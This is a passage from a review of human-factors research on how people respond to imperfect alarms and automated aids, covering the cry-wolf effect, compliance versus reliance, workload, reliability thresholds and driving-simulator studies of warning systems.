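At a PPV of 0.3, for example, the average combines five people who ignored nearly every alarm, one who answered nearly every alarm and five who answered about half. Even the people who answered only some alarms responded more often than matching predicts. This difference was statistically significant, or nearly so, at every PPV except 0.3, where a test on five people could have detected only a large difference.

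Under the two-point scoring, participants would have scored highest by ignoring every alarm when the PPV was below 0.5. At a PPV of 0.3, about 47 of every 100 containers set off an alarm. A participant who ignored all 47 would gain about 37 points, and one who answered 47% of them would gain about 2. The difference equals the points for about 23 correct chemical orders in the main task, before counting the time spent answering alarms. Manzey and colleagues think these participants were reluctant to ignore alarms outright and settled on a compromise. Meyer saw a similar reluctance in the 2001 production task, where people adjusted partly to how informative a warning was but kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment.

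Half of the participants whose alarms had PPVs between 0.3 and 0.7 answered nearly all alarms or nearly none, compared with about a tenth in the 1995 experiment by Bliss and colleagues. Whether participants could check the alarms may explain some of the difference. Manzey and colleagues report that Bliss, in a 2003 review of his own studies, found that at most 12% of people used an all-or-none strategy when they could check alarms, and up to 52% when they could not.

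Wiczorek and Manzey analysed trust ratings from what appear to be the same 56 students. Participants' response rate had a correlation of 0.65 with the PPV they perceived and 0.35 with their trust in the alarms. A further analysis found no sign that perceived PPV affected responses through trust. These results fit the prediction that people weigh the PPV against the stakes and that trust adds nothing. But trust was lowest at a PPV of 0.5 and higher at 0.1, when nine alarms in ten were false. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the ratings mostly reflected how predictable the alarms were. Someone who is confident that an alarm is false can give a high trust rating and still ignore it, so the results are weak evidence about trust in the usual sense.

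In the later experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, 80 students judged whether products were faulty from the lengths of bars on a screen, with advice from an automated aid. Students who trusted the aid more did follow it more. Unlike the operators in the chemical plant, the students had their own evidence to weigh against the advice.

Manzey and colleagues argue that if operators cannot check an alarm and its PPV is above 0.5, designers might as well automate the response, since people will answer nearly every alarm anyway. For less reliable alarms about serious dangers, they recommend requiring operators to respond every time, as airline pilots already must with their collision avoidance system.

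### When the operator can check

In another of these experiments, 80 students could check a container before deciding. To do so, they opened a menu, chose the container and waited two seconds for a heat image that was always accurate. Checking took about eight seconds in all, during which they could not order chemicals.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Checking was the most common response at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7, and nobody ignored 90% of alarms. Of the 32 people with PPVs of 0.1 or 0.3, only two ignored more than half of the alarms in the second block. At a PPV of 0.9, people mostly responded without checking, but only four or five of the 16 people in that group did so for nearly all alarms. The rest responded to between 23% and 82% of alarms without checking, and checked others.

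People made better decisions with the less reliable alarms. They were right about 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, but 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9, because they checked less when they expected the alarm to be true.

Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most often when half of the alarms were correct, but this did not happen. When 90% of alarms were correct, people accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container, but when only 10% were correct, they would not accept a 10% risk of passing a faulty one, although the penalty was the same. The story about a chemical plant may have made passing a faulty container seem worse than the points implied. Or people may mind an error less if they made it by following the system than by ignoring it.

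The authors call the checking at low PPVs "over-checking", but a rough calculation suggests that this is a fair description only at a PPV of 0.1. In the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, people who could check placed an average of 14 fewer orders per block than those who could not, a loss of about 21 points. At a PPV of 0.1, checking earned about 13 points more from the alarms than ignoring them all would have, so it was slightly wasteful. At 0.3, it earned about 48 points more, over twice the loss. The calculation compares different people and assumes that the lost orders were spread evenly over the three groups.

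Making the check longer had little effect on how people responded to alarms. In an experiment with 60 students, each check covered pressure as well as temperature and took about 14 seconds. The students checked slightly less overall, but checking was still the most common response up to a PPV of 0.7. Only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms. These results are encouraging for operators such as air traffic controllers, who can compare an alert with the radar picture if they have time.

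### Workload

In the last of the four experiments, another 60 students had less time because they had a third task as well as the eight-second check. They had to change the coolant in the plant's tanks by opening and closing valves in the right order. Each change took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points.

When participants had more than two tasks, they ignored most alarms with a PPV of 0.1, and three of the 12 people in the group ignored more than 90%. At 0.3 and 0.5, participants still mostly checked whether the alarm was right. At 0.7, they mostly responded without checking, whereas people with only two tasks had mostly checked. The extra work thus made people more likely to ignore the least reliable alarms and to obey the more reliable ones without checking.

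The experiments do not show why a third task changed behaviour more than a longer check did. A longer check takes more time away from other work, and a third task makes that time more valuable. Leaving a valve sequence half finished may be more disruptive than missing a sum, or people may find it harder to remember to check when they have three things to do.

Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, varied workload within each session. Thirty students did a tracking task and a resource-management task while a second screen, at right angles to the first, gave engine alarms with a PPV of 0.18. To respond, a student turned away and called up the oil temperature and pressure, then decided whether to reset the engine. In the middle half of each 30-minute session, an autopilot did the tracking and the resource-management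 task became easier. Students looked into 51% of alarms when workload was low and 40% when it was high. These figures combine sessions that used an ordinary alarm with sessions that used one indicating how likely a problem was.

The scoring made the decision to look a close one. For a true alarm, looking and then correctly resetting the engine earned three points, while ignoring it lost three, a difference of six. For a false alarm, looking and then cancelling earned zero, while ignoring it earned one. Looking was therefore the better choice under the response rule whenever the PPV was above 1/7, or about 14%. A PPV of 18% is only just above that, so a slightly greater loss on the students' other tasks could have made ignoring the ordinary alarm reasonable.

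Manzey and colleagues also cite a 2000 experiment by Bliss and Dunn, which found that extra work strengthened the cry-wolf effect when false alarms were frequent. The evidence is consistent that busy people neglect unreliable alarms more, but Manzey's results suggest that a heavier workload leads to more direct compliance with reliable ones.

### How far the results carry

Manzey and colleagues varied the PPV only by changing the share of faulty containers. Participants who answered more alarms at a high PPV were probably still taking the light into account, not just reacting to how often faults occurred. In the group with a PPV of 0.9, 59% of the containers with a green light were faulty, so reworking all of those would have earned more points than passing them. But when participants could not check the containers, only two of the ten in this group reworked nearly all of those with a green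 light, and the other eight still treated red and green differently.

A larger problem is that the NPV fell from 0.98 to 0.41 as the PPV rose. When participants had two tasks and were able to check, they checked almost no green lights at an NPV of 0.98 but about 40% at 0.93. Those checks took time they could have spent on alarms, so a difference in how two groups responded to alarms may be partly due to how often each group checked green lights. With a third task, the same fall in NPV raised checking to only about 9% of green lights.

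Wiczorek and Meyer kept the base rate constant by making half of all products faulty, and varied the accuracy of the aid. One aid had a PPV and NPV of 0.9 and was better than the students' own judgement, while the other had values of 0.7 and was worse. The students followed the better aid too little and also used the worse one, which they should have ignored. Feedback on whether each decision was right increased their use of the better aid but did not reduce their use of the worse one. The same imperfect adjustment therefore appears even when the base rate is constant, although the PPV and NPV still changed together.

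The number of alarms also rose with the PPV in Manzey's experiments, from about 42 per 100 containers in the group at 0.1 to about 72 in the group at 0.9. The people who heard the most alarms ignored the fewest, so in a session of less than an hour, the accuracy of the alarms mattered more than their number. A session that short cannot show how a nurse responds after months of alarms.

Alarms came every 10 to 20 seconds, so participants were always expecting the next one. *High visual salience of alert signals can lead to a counterintuitive increase* reports four experiments in which an alert accompanied one trial in eight and participants seldom missed it. The paper suggests that this frequency probably helped, as did using both sound and light. An operator who hears a particular alarm once a year doesn't get such frequent practice.

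The stakes were small and, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge, unrealistic in other ways. A miss was penalized no more heavily than a false alarm, so people may have ignored more alarms than they would in a real plant. Responding took only a few clicks, so they may have answered reliable alarms more readily than operators whose response involves real work. Participants also had a check that was never wrong, which few operators have. Nearly all of them were students, without the training or procedures that professionals use to decide which alarms to answer.

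Response rates also do not show whether an alert helped. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested warning sounds in videos of road scenes. In the first experiment, the sounds were 80% reliable and their only errors were in timing. An early sound helped people find a hazard about 0.4 seconds sooner. In the second, which included false alarms, equally reliable sounds gave no meaningful benefit. Hazards also occurred at a different rate in the two experiments, so false alarms may not fully explain the difference.

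Few alarms in these experiments had a PPV below 0.1, but an alarm for a rare danger can easily have a PPV of 0.01. Bustamante and Bliss ran some sessions with an alarm that indicated how likely a problem was, and its low-likelihood signal had a PPV of about 0.05. Students looked into 27% of the false alarms in those sessions, nearly all of which were low-likelihood signals. It is unclear whether the response rate would fall almost to zero at a PPV of 0.01 or level off before then. Some participants kept responding to Meyer's worthless warnings, which is some reason to expect the rate to level off, at least where people lose little by responding.

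## Laboratory experiments comparing false alarms with misses

In most of the experiments described so far, the number of misses changed along with the number of false alarms. To separate the effects of each error, experimenters build two versions of an aid that are wrong about equally often, one that mostly gives false alarms and one that mostly misses dangers. Meyer's distinction implies that false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses only reliance. If an alarm often sounds when there is no danger but never misses a real one, the operator still has no reason to keep watch while it is silent.

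Compliance is easier to observe than reliance. Experimenters time how long people take to answer an alert, or to look at the instrument it refers to. Someone who relies on silence does nothing visible, so experimenters measure reliance indirectly. They may use eye tracking to measure how long people look at the raw data (the gauges or displays that the aid monitors) while the aid is silent. They may measure performance on a second task during silence, since watching the gauges takes attention away from it. Or they may time how long people take to notice a danger that the aid has missed, with longer times indicating greater reliance.

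### Simulated drones and cockpits

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments with 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for system failures. With unreliable aids, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of the failures, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were "relatively independent". A year later, in a paper with Jason McCarley, they described the results more cautiously, writing that false alarms had seemed to reduce reliance too, but that the measures of the other tasks were too insensitive to confirm this.

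In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (2005), Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots doing similar tasks. Each pilot faced ten system failures. One aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while another gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

| Aid | Gaze on gauges during silence | Time from alert to first look, when busy | Failures detected when busy |
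|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 s (from the failure) | 92% |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 4.5 s | 100% |
| Mostly false alarms | 11.3% | 16 s | 42% |
| Mostly misses | 18.6% | 4.0 s | 58% |

The pilots whose aid mostly missed failures behaved as Meyer's distinction predicts. Compared with pilots who had a perfect aid, they watched the gauges more during silence but looked just as promptly after an alert. The pilots whose aid mostly gave false alarms were slow to look after an alert, then spent about seven seconds longer than the perfect-aid group examining the gauges before they responded. They also watched the gauges about twice as much during silence as the perfect-aid group. Some of this watching was justified, because their aid missed one failure.

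Wickens and Colcombe changed the threshold of a traffic alert so that it produced more false alarms and fewer misses. In their first experiment, the two-level alert gave ten false alarms and ten misses for every 80 aircraft. In the second, with 12 new pilots, it gave 16 false alarms and four misses. Average error on the flight-control task fell from 274 to 245, and this may have been because pilots spent less time watching the traffic when they had fewer misses to fear. The cry-wolf effect was slight. Responses were about a second slower, and only when the flying was easy or the alert had three levels. However, this was a mild test of false alarms, because the positive predictive value (PPV) of the two-level alert fell only from 0.78 to 0.72.

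The same pilots were much better at telling conflicts from safe passes in the second experiment (d′ = 3.38) than in the first (d′ = 1.89). Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave conflicts more time to develop, but they leave much of the improvement unexplained. Their evidence from missed conflicts is also unclear, because they report higher reliance on the two-level alert in the second experiment in their results section but lower reliance in their discussion.

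### When false alarms reduce reliance

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley designed a more sensitive test, described in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006) and published as a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key when the gauge's value left a safe range, a failure that occurred in half of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no automated aid and another had a perfect one. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, while the fourth group's missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms. The experimenters told the last two groups which kind of error to expect.

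| Aid | Alerts in 80 trials | Time to respond to a failure with a true alert | Tracking error before any alert or failure | Accuracy (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.91 s (no alert) | 131 | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0.41 s | 98 | 3.20 |
| False alarms only | 72 | 1.69 s | 243 | 2.04 |
| Misses only | 8 | 0.37 s | 182 | 2.61 |

(The text of the paper gives the first two tracking figures the other way round, which contradicts its statement that the perfect aid seemed to improve tracking.)

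Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid missed four out of five failures responded to its alerts as fast as students with a perfect aid. False alarms made responses about four times slower and also appear to have reduced reliance. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. Yet when the aid was silent, their tracking error was about two and a half times that of the perfect-aid group. They also did worse on both tasks than students with no aid.

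The false-alarm group may have tracked poorly because students looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alert, not because they doubted the silence. An alert sounded in nine out of ten of their trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, and they then had to check it against a difficult gauge. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation and object that preparation should have made responses faster, but responses were slower. They also found the same poor tracking in trials where no alert came, but a student could not have known at the start of such a trial that it would stay silent. The students' answers suggest little loss of reliance, since the false-alarm group agreed with a correctly silent aid 92% of the time and the perfect-aid group 93%.

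Wiczorek and colleagues also found crossover in people's decisions. They suspected that earlier results might depend on aids that never made one of the two errors, so they gave 60 students aids that made both. The students searched pictures for a target, and a red or green signal appeared before each picture. Two groups had an NPV of 0.90 and a PPV of either 0.75 or 0.95, and the other two had a PPV of 0.90 and an NPV of either 0.75 or 0.95. Changing the NPV had no detectable effect on compliance, but changing the PPV had a large effect on reliance. At a PPV of 0.75, students did not rely on the green signal, even though it was right nine times in ten. They were about as ready to report a target after seeing it as with no signal. Each comparison involved only about 30 people, so misses may have had a small effect on compliance that the experiment could not detect.

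Other work finds compliance and reliance more separate. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. Compliance without checking rose with PPV (regression coefficient 0.74), and reliance without checking rose with NPV (0.89). Schuler then had 125 people do a tracking task and search pictures for threats, and told them after each trial whether they had been right. Participants adapted their responses to alarms and to silences independently. Regular feedback may help people learn that an aid is good in one respect and poor in the other, although Wiczorek and colleagues also gave feedback on every trial and still found crossover.

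Simple theories of trust have difficulty explaining one-way crossover. Rice (2009), in *Examining single- and multiple process theories of trust in automation*, asked whether people have one overall trust in an aid or several kinds. If they had only one, misses should slow responses to alerts, but in these experiments they did not. If the kinds were fully separate, false alarms should not make anyone watch the gauges. However, Dixon and colleagues warn that their result is not enough to reject a single process, because overall trust might fall after any error but affect reliance sooner than compliance.

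### Noticeable errors or fragile reliance

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do wider damage than misses because they are more noticeable. An operator who checks a false alarm discovers the mistake at once, but may find out about a miss much later or never. Operators may then conclude that the aid is unreliable in general, both when it alerts and when it stays silent. False alarms also interrupt operators, and the false-alarm group in their experiment heard 72 alerts, compared with 40 in the perfect-aid group.

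The picture-search experiment counts against simple versions of both ideas. A red or green signal appeared on every aided trial, and students learned of every error immediately, so false alarms were no more conspicuous than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues allow that people might still pay more attention to a red signal and so remember its failures better. Alternatively, they suggest that reliance is the more fragile behaviour. People may be more afraid of missing a danger than of reacting to a false alarm, so anything that lowers their opinion of an aid makes them start checking for danger when it gives no warning.

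In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), Wiczorek and Meyer studied these effects by varying how dangerous the task seemed. They note that Rice and McCarley (2011) and Meyer, Wiczorek and Guenzler (2014) had also found that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, while misses reduce only reliance. Seventy-two students searched blurred pictures for the digit 3. Half were told they were screening for cancer with a red and green alarm, and the rest were told they were sorting two kinds of tissue with a decision aid in two shades of blue. Students gained ten points for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one, and they could give up two points to look at a picture again.

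When the task was cancer screening, students with a false-alarm-prone aid (positive predictive value (PPV) 0.6, negative predictive value (NPV) 0.8) often looked again after both signals. When the task was sorting tissue, they looked again much less, and about equally often after each signal. Students whose aid had a PPV and NPV of 0.8 looked again more after "no target" than after "target", although both signals were equally trustworthy. This difference favours the idea that reliance is fragile.

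The same preference for checking "no target" signals appeared in the tissue-sorting version, where neither answer was supposed to mean danger. Wiczorek and Meyer think that students may still have worried about overlooking the 3, which only one kind of picture contained. The interaction between task description, aid type and signal type was also not significant. The evidence that perceived danger causes the crossover is therefore suggestive at best. Schuler's meta-analysis gives some further support for fragile reliance because checking fell more steeply as NPV rose than as PPV rose, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

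These explanations would call for different remedies. If false alarms do more damage because people notice them more, regularly reporting how many dangers the aid had caught and missed might correct their impression of it. If people distrust silence because they fear misses, such a report would help only if the aid's negative predictive value (the share of its silences that are correct) was very high. In either case, lowering the alarm threshold so that operators can stop watching the raw data may help less than expected, because the extra false alarms can make them start watching again.

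### The 70% figure

In the experiments with the drone and the gauge, some people did worse with an imperfect aid than others did with none. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, tried to find the reliability below which an aid does harm. They defined reliability as the share of all occasions on which the aid was correct, whether it gave an alert or stayed silent. From 16 studies they took 35 comparisons between people with and without an aid, scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, and fitted a line through the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

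Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance and excluded studies without a proper comparison group. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated the crossing point at 65%, with a confidence interval of 39% to 72%. Only nine comparisons showed any harm, and all nine came from the 2006 drone experiments and the gauge experiment, both run by the same research group. Without those two studies, they could not have estimated a crossing point.

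Reliability is also a poor measure for rare dangers, because most correct responses are silences. If one occasion in 1,000 is dangerous, a device that never sounds is 99.9% reliable. The 99% system described earlier is far above the 70% mark, although 91% of its alerts are false. When Rein and colleagues assessed software that predicts conflicts between aircraft, it passed or failed their standard depending on how many correct silences they counted.

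The figure also does not distinguish false alarms from misses. Both imperfect aids in the gauge experiment were 60% reliable, but students whose aid gave false alarms detected failures more slowly and less accurately than the unaided group, while those whose aid missed failures did about as well as that group. PPV did not predict the benefit of an aid either in the comparisons that Rein and colleagues collected. In one visual search experiment, an aid with a PPV of only 23% greatly improved people's performance, but they had no other task for its false alarms to interrupt.

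The 70% figure therefore roughly describes a few laboratory tasks in which dangers were common, and a designer could not apply it as a standard for a collision warning. A poor aid can do harm even though people could ignore it. Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that people often keep depending on an aid when they would do better without it. False alarms also interrupt people who have decided to ignore them.

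### Obvious errors and difficult ones

Two aids with identical error rates can earn different amounts of trust if one of them fails on easier cases. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found that people distrusted a detection aid, and underestimated its reliability, when it made mistakes on images that seemed easy to them. This is probably because people judge what a machine should be able to detect by what they can see themselves. Someone who overlooks a large, clear object would probably also overlook a small, faint one, so an obvious error suggests many others. That inference is less reliable for a machine than for a colleague, because a machine may fail on images that people find easy and succeed on images they find hard.

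Madhavan and colleagues also found that misses and false alarms damaged trust by similar amounts when both were easy to see. This supports the idea that false alarms usually do more harm because people notice them more.

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments, each with 33 people. Participants saw sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks, with red ellipses over everyone an AI system had supposedly detected. Müller had placed the ellipses by hand to control the errors. Participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 and explained their ratings. In the first experiment, the average rating was 95 when the AI found everyone, 66 when it missed someone who was hard to see, and 54 when it missed someone in plain sight. Missing a person who was hard to see therefore lowered the average rating by about 29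 points, and missing one in plain sight lowered it by only 12 more. The 12-point difference may not be due to visibility alone, because the people who were hard to see were often further away, where a train would have more time to brake.

The position of the missed person affected ratings more than any other factor. When the AI missed someone who was hard to see, the average rating was 36 if that person was in the train's path and within 40 metres, and 82 if they were clear of the track and more than 80 metres away. Participants seem to have rated the AI partly on whether it would prevent a collision, although they had been told that its only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger.

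In the second experiment, false alarms, such as an ellipse over a safety vest or a poster, received an average rating of 79, compared with 65 for misses. Most of this difference came from missed people who were close to the train or in its path. The two errors received similar ratings when they occurred more than 40 metres away and clear of the track. In the third experiment, adding a false alarm to a miss lowered the rating by 6 points, whereas a false alarm alone had lowered it by 16 in the second experiment.

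The participants who gave these ratings were in a very different situation from those in the experiments where false alarms did more damage than misses, so the results may not conflict. They could see every error, had no other task to be interrupted and never had to act on an alert. They were also laypeople rating an AI's performance, which differs from trusting or using it. Müller cites a 2025 study by Huegli and colleagues in which a detector's mistakes reduced people's performance without reducing their trust. Studies of drivers also find that both false alarms and misses can lower trust. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2019) recorded the lowest ratings in drives where every alarm was missing. Individuals also differ, and in *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) sorted 70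 drivers into believers, disbelievers and people whose trust changed with the latest event.

### Aids that almost never miss

A very good aid creates a different problem, because people stop looking for what it might miss. In the eye-tracking experiment, pilots with a perfect aid looked at the gauges less than half as much as pilots with no aid. This did no harm because the aid never failed, but they would have been less able to notice a failure. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh described such reduced monitoring in 1993 as a form of complacency. The danger is greatest when an aid first fails after working properly for a long time.

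In the simulated chemical plant, students with two tasks checked almost no green lights when the negative predictive value (NPV) was 0.98, meaning that 98% of green lights were correct. About one container in 100 was faulty but had a green light, and the students missed nearly all of these.

Checking the raw data while an alarm is silent is worthwhile only if the operator gives up less than (1 − NPV) × B by doing so, where B is the benefit of catching a danger. In the chemical plant, with an NPV of 0.98 and B equal to four points, a check was worth 0.08 points. Students could earn more than that by ordering chemicals in the eight seconds a check took, so they were right not to check when the light was green. A pilot for whom a missed failure could be fatal has a far larger B, and a glance at a gauge takes much less than eight seconds. To show that someone relies too much on silence, a researcher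 therefore has to show that checking would have been worthwhile, not just that the person missed something.

Operators outside the laboratory may also overestimate the negative predictive value (NPV). They can learn it only from the misses they discover, and they discover fewer when they check less often. A sensor that has begun to fail may seem as dependable as before, because without checking, operators can't tell whether a silent alarm has missed a hazard or there is no hazard to detect.

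Experiments with frequent misses cannot measure over-reliance, because participants expect the misses. In the gauge experiment, students whose aid missed 32 of 40 failures accepted its silence in only 5% of those cases. To study over-reliance, an experimenter has to let an aid work correctly for a long time and then make it fail. Each participant provides only one such observation, because after the first miss they know the aid can miss a failure.

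## Driving simulators: Yamada and Kuchar and the studies since

Drivers can change how dangerous their task is, unlike the students who watched a gauge in the laboratory. A driver who expects a warning before every hazard may go faster, follow more closely or look at the road less, any of which makes a hazard harder to avoid if no warning comes. A more accurate warning system may therefore prevent fewer crashes than we would expect from its error rates. Researchers can measure these changes in behaviour in a driving simulator.

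### Yamada and Kuchar's experiment

Yamada and Kuchar (2006), in *Preliminary study of behavioral and safety effects of driver dependence*, had people drive in a simulator with a system that warned of threats in the roadway. They compared four conditions that differed in warning accuracy. Keiichi Yamada worked at Toyota Central R&D Labs in Japan. James Kuchar, an engineer, had proposed judging an alert by comparing what would happen with and without it.

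They defined accuracy by the miss rate and the positive predictive value (PPV). Unlike a false alarm rate, neither measure depends on how many safe occasions an experimenter counts in a drive.

An experimenter can also vary the miss rate and the positive predictive value (PPV) separately. If a drive contains 20 threats, a system with a miss rate of 20% warns of 16 of them. Adding 16 false alarms gives a PPV of 0.5, and adding 48 gives a PPV of 0.25, with the same four misses in both cases.

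Yamada and Kuchar measured how fast people drove and how quickly they reacted with the accelerator and brake pedals. They also estimated the probability of a collision in each of the four conditions. They proposed using these measurements and estimates together to judge how much drivers depend on a warning system and how that dependence affects safety.

The paper's abstract gives the direction of the main results but not their size. Average speed fell as the miss rate rose, which Yamada and Kuchar interpret as reduced reliance on the warnings. Drivers reacted more slowly with both pedals as PPV fell, which they interpret as reduced compliance. Both results agree with Meyer's distinction, but the abstract links each behaviour to only one kind of error, so it does not show whether false alarms also reduce reliance.

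Speed is a useful measure of reliance because drivers choose it before they know whether a threat is coming. But a driver may also slow down for a while after a fright, whatever they think of the warning system, and a system that misses more threats causes more frights. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could tell drivers how often the system will fail, then measure their speed before the first miss.

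Yamada and Kuchar also concluded that performance does not necessarily follow the quality of the warning system or the trend in drivers' ratings. A carmaker that chose between versions of a system by error rate or drivers' preferences might therefore not choose the safest. Yamada and Kuchar recommended measuring performance objectively instead.

Later papers do not always describe these findings accurately. Zhou and Liao (2023), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, cite the experiment as evidence that misses and excessive false alarms "both degrade trust and adversely affect performance". In the experiment's abstract, the findings on misses and false alarms are about speed and pedal reactions. A driver can slow down because a system misses threats and still give it the same trust rating.

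### How behaviour can offset reliability

The chance that a threat ends in a collision depends on whether the driver gets a warning and on what the driver does in either case. Let m be the miss rate, W the collision risk when the driver gets a warning, and U the risk when the driver gets none:

collision risk per threat = (1 − m) × W + m × U

Engineers can lower m by improving the sensor, but W and U also depend on the driver. Speed affects both. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, needs about 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h if the driver takes one second to react. Driving 10% faster adds about 4 metres, and so does reacting 0.3 seconds later. Looking away from the road mostly raises U, because a warning can bring the driver's attention back. False alarms raise W if they make drivers slower to act on true warnings, although the formula has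 no term for them.

The following example uses invented figures. A carmaker replaces a system that misses 30% of threats with one that misses 10%.

| | Miss rate | Risk when warned | Risk when not warned | Risk per threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 30% | 2% | 10% | 4.4% |
| New system, driving unchanged | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
| New system, faster and less attentive driving | 10% | 3% | 20% | 4.7% |
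| New system, slower response because of false alarms | 10% | 4% | 10% | 4.6% |

If drivers behave as before, the new system cuts the risk by more than a third. If they respond to its better record by driving faster and watching less, the risk ends up slightly higher than with the old system. The risk also ends up slightly higher if the carmaker reduced misses by lowering the alert threshold and the extra false alarms make drivers slow to respond.

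The fivefold difference between 2% and 10% is realistic for at least one situation. Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002), in *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions*, tested distracted drivers in a high-fidelity simulator. Early warnings reduced collisions by 80.7% compared with no warning, and late warnings reduced them by 50%. The warnings worked by getting drivers to lift their foot from the accelerator sooner, and did not make them brake harder or move to the brake pedal more quickly. Some drivers did not comply, and Lee and colleagues warn that nuisance alarms in real cars could make noncompliance more common, which would raise W.

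A system that changes behaviour for the worse can still be better than none. If the risk per threat without any system were 8% in the invented example, every row of the table would be an improvement, including the one in which drivers speed up. Suzuki and Yamada (2006), in *Effectiveness of Collision Avoidance Assistance System with Consideration of Driver's Dependence*, found this pattern in a simulator. (The journal gives this Yamada's first name as Kiichi.) Drivers who depended on the system braked later, but the combined error frequency of driver and system was still lower than without the system. Suzuki and Yamada (2011), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Driving Support System for Collision Avoidance*, applied the same approach to alarms at intersections. Their "integrated error" counts the failures of both the system and the driver, whose reliability changes with trust and dependence.

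A simpler experiment gave similar results. In *The influence of false and missing alarms of safety system*, Masuda, Haga and colleagues had people steer a vehicle across an intersection on a computer screen. They could see the crossing traffic only by moving a joystick to look left or right, but in most conditions lights indicated whether a vehicle was coming in each lane. In the second of two experiments, 16 people crossed more often and looked around less per crossing when they had the lights, even if the lights gave false alarms or missed vehicles. They also had fewer collisions. Because they crossed more often, their collisions per crossing must have fallen even more than their total collisions.

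People in this experiment crossed less often when the lights missed vehicles than when they gave false alarms. Similarly, Yamada and Kuchar's drivers went slower when the miss rate was high. But everyone in the crossing experiment did the condition without lights first, so practice may explain some of the lights' apparent benefit.

In the first experiment by Masuda and colleagues, 11 people experienced about half as many errors. They collided more often when the lights missed some vehicles than when the lights made no errors, but only two collisions involved a vehicle the lights had missed. Masuda and colleagues suggest that the misses confused people about when to cross. If so, misses can raise the collision risk even for threats the system detects.

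False alarms can occasionally protect a driver. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites *The Car That Cried Wolf*, a 2019 simulator study by Fu, Sibi and colleagues. Drivers whose collision system was oversensitive had learned to ignore it, so a miss in a critical situation affected them less than it affected drivers whose system had been perfect, which corresponds to a lower U in the formula. Ignoring warnings also raises W, so whether these drivers are safer overall depends on how often the system misses a threat.

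Counting collisions is rarely enough to compare two systems. An experimenter would need about 2,100 threats per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the collision rates of 4.4% and 2.8% in the table, at the 5% significance level. Researchers therefore measure speed, reaction time and braking, which show differences with far fewer drivers. They then have to work out how those differences affect the risk of a collision, because drivers who react faster are not necessarily at lower risk if they also drive faster.

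### False alarms that make sense to the driver

Two systems with the same PPV can affect drivers very differently. Lees and Lee compared false alarms, which drivers could not explain, with unnecessary alarms, which drivers could explain. They split 64 drivers, aged 20 to 35, into four groups of 16. Half of each group also searched lists of phrases on a touchscreen, which took their eyes off the road.

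Each person drove for about 27 minutes along a busy urban road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour and met 17 events. Twelve were harmless, such as a parked car straightening its position or the car ahead slowing gently to turn right. Four were dangerous, more severe versions of the harmless events, in which the parked car pulled out or the car ahead braked twice as hard. In the last event, the car ahead suddenly changed lanes and a parked car pulled out in front of the driver.

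| Group | Alarms at the 5 dangerous events | Alarms at the 12 harmless events | Alarms without an event | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Unnecessary alarms | 5 | 12 | 0 | 3.8 |
| False alarms | 5 | 0 | 12 | 2.5 |
| No system | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

The system that gave false alarms and the one that gave unnecessary alarms both had a PPV of 5/17, or 29%, and neither missed a danger. Drivers braked after 82% of the unnecessary alarms and slowed by an average of 3.35 metres per second. They braked after 35% of the false alarms and slowed by only 0.23 metres per second. Much of this difference is common sense, because drivers had a reason to brake when they saw a car drifting into the lane but not when they saw nothing unusual.

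The dangerous events are better evidence of a cry-wolf effect, because every group with a system got the same true alarms. Excluding the sudden final event, drivers who had received false alarms slowed less than those with the accurate system and about as much as those with no system. They also swerved more often than drivers who had received accurate or unnecessary alarms. Lees and Lee think these drivers braked too little or too late and then had to steer away from the danger.

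Drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often at the dangerous events than any other group. They trusted their system about as much as drivers with the accurate one did, and the difference between 3.8 and 3.3 was not statistically significant. These results support the idea that drivers learn something useful from an alarm if they can see what triggered it.

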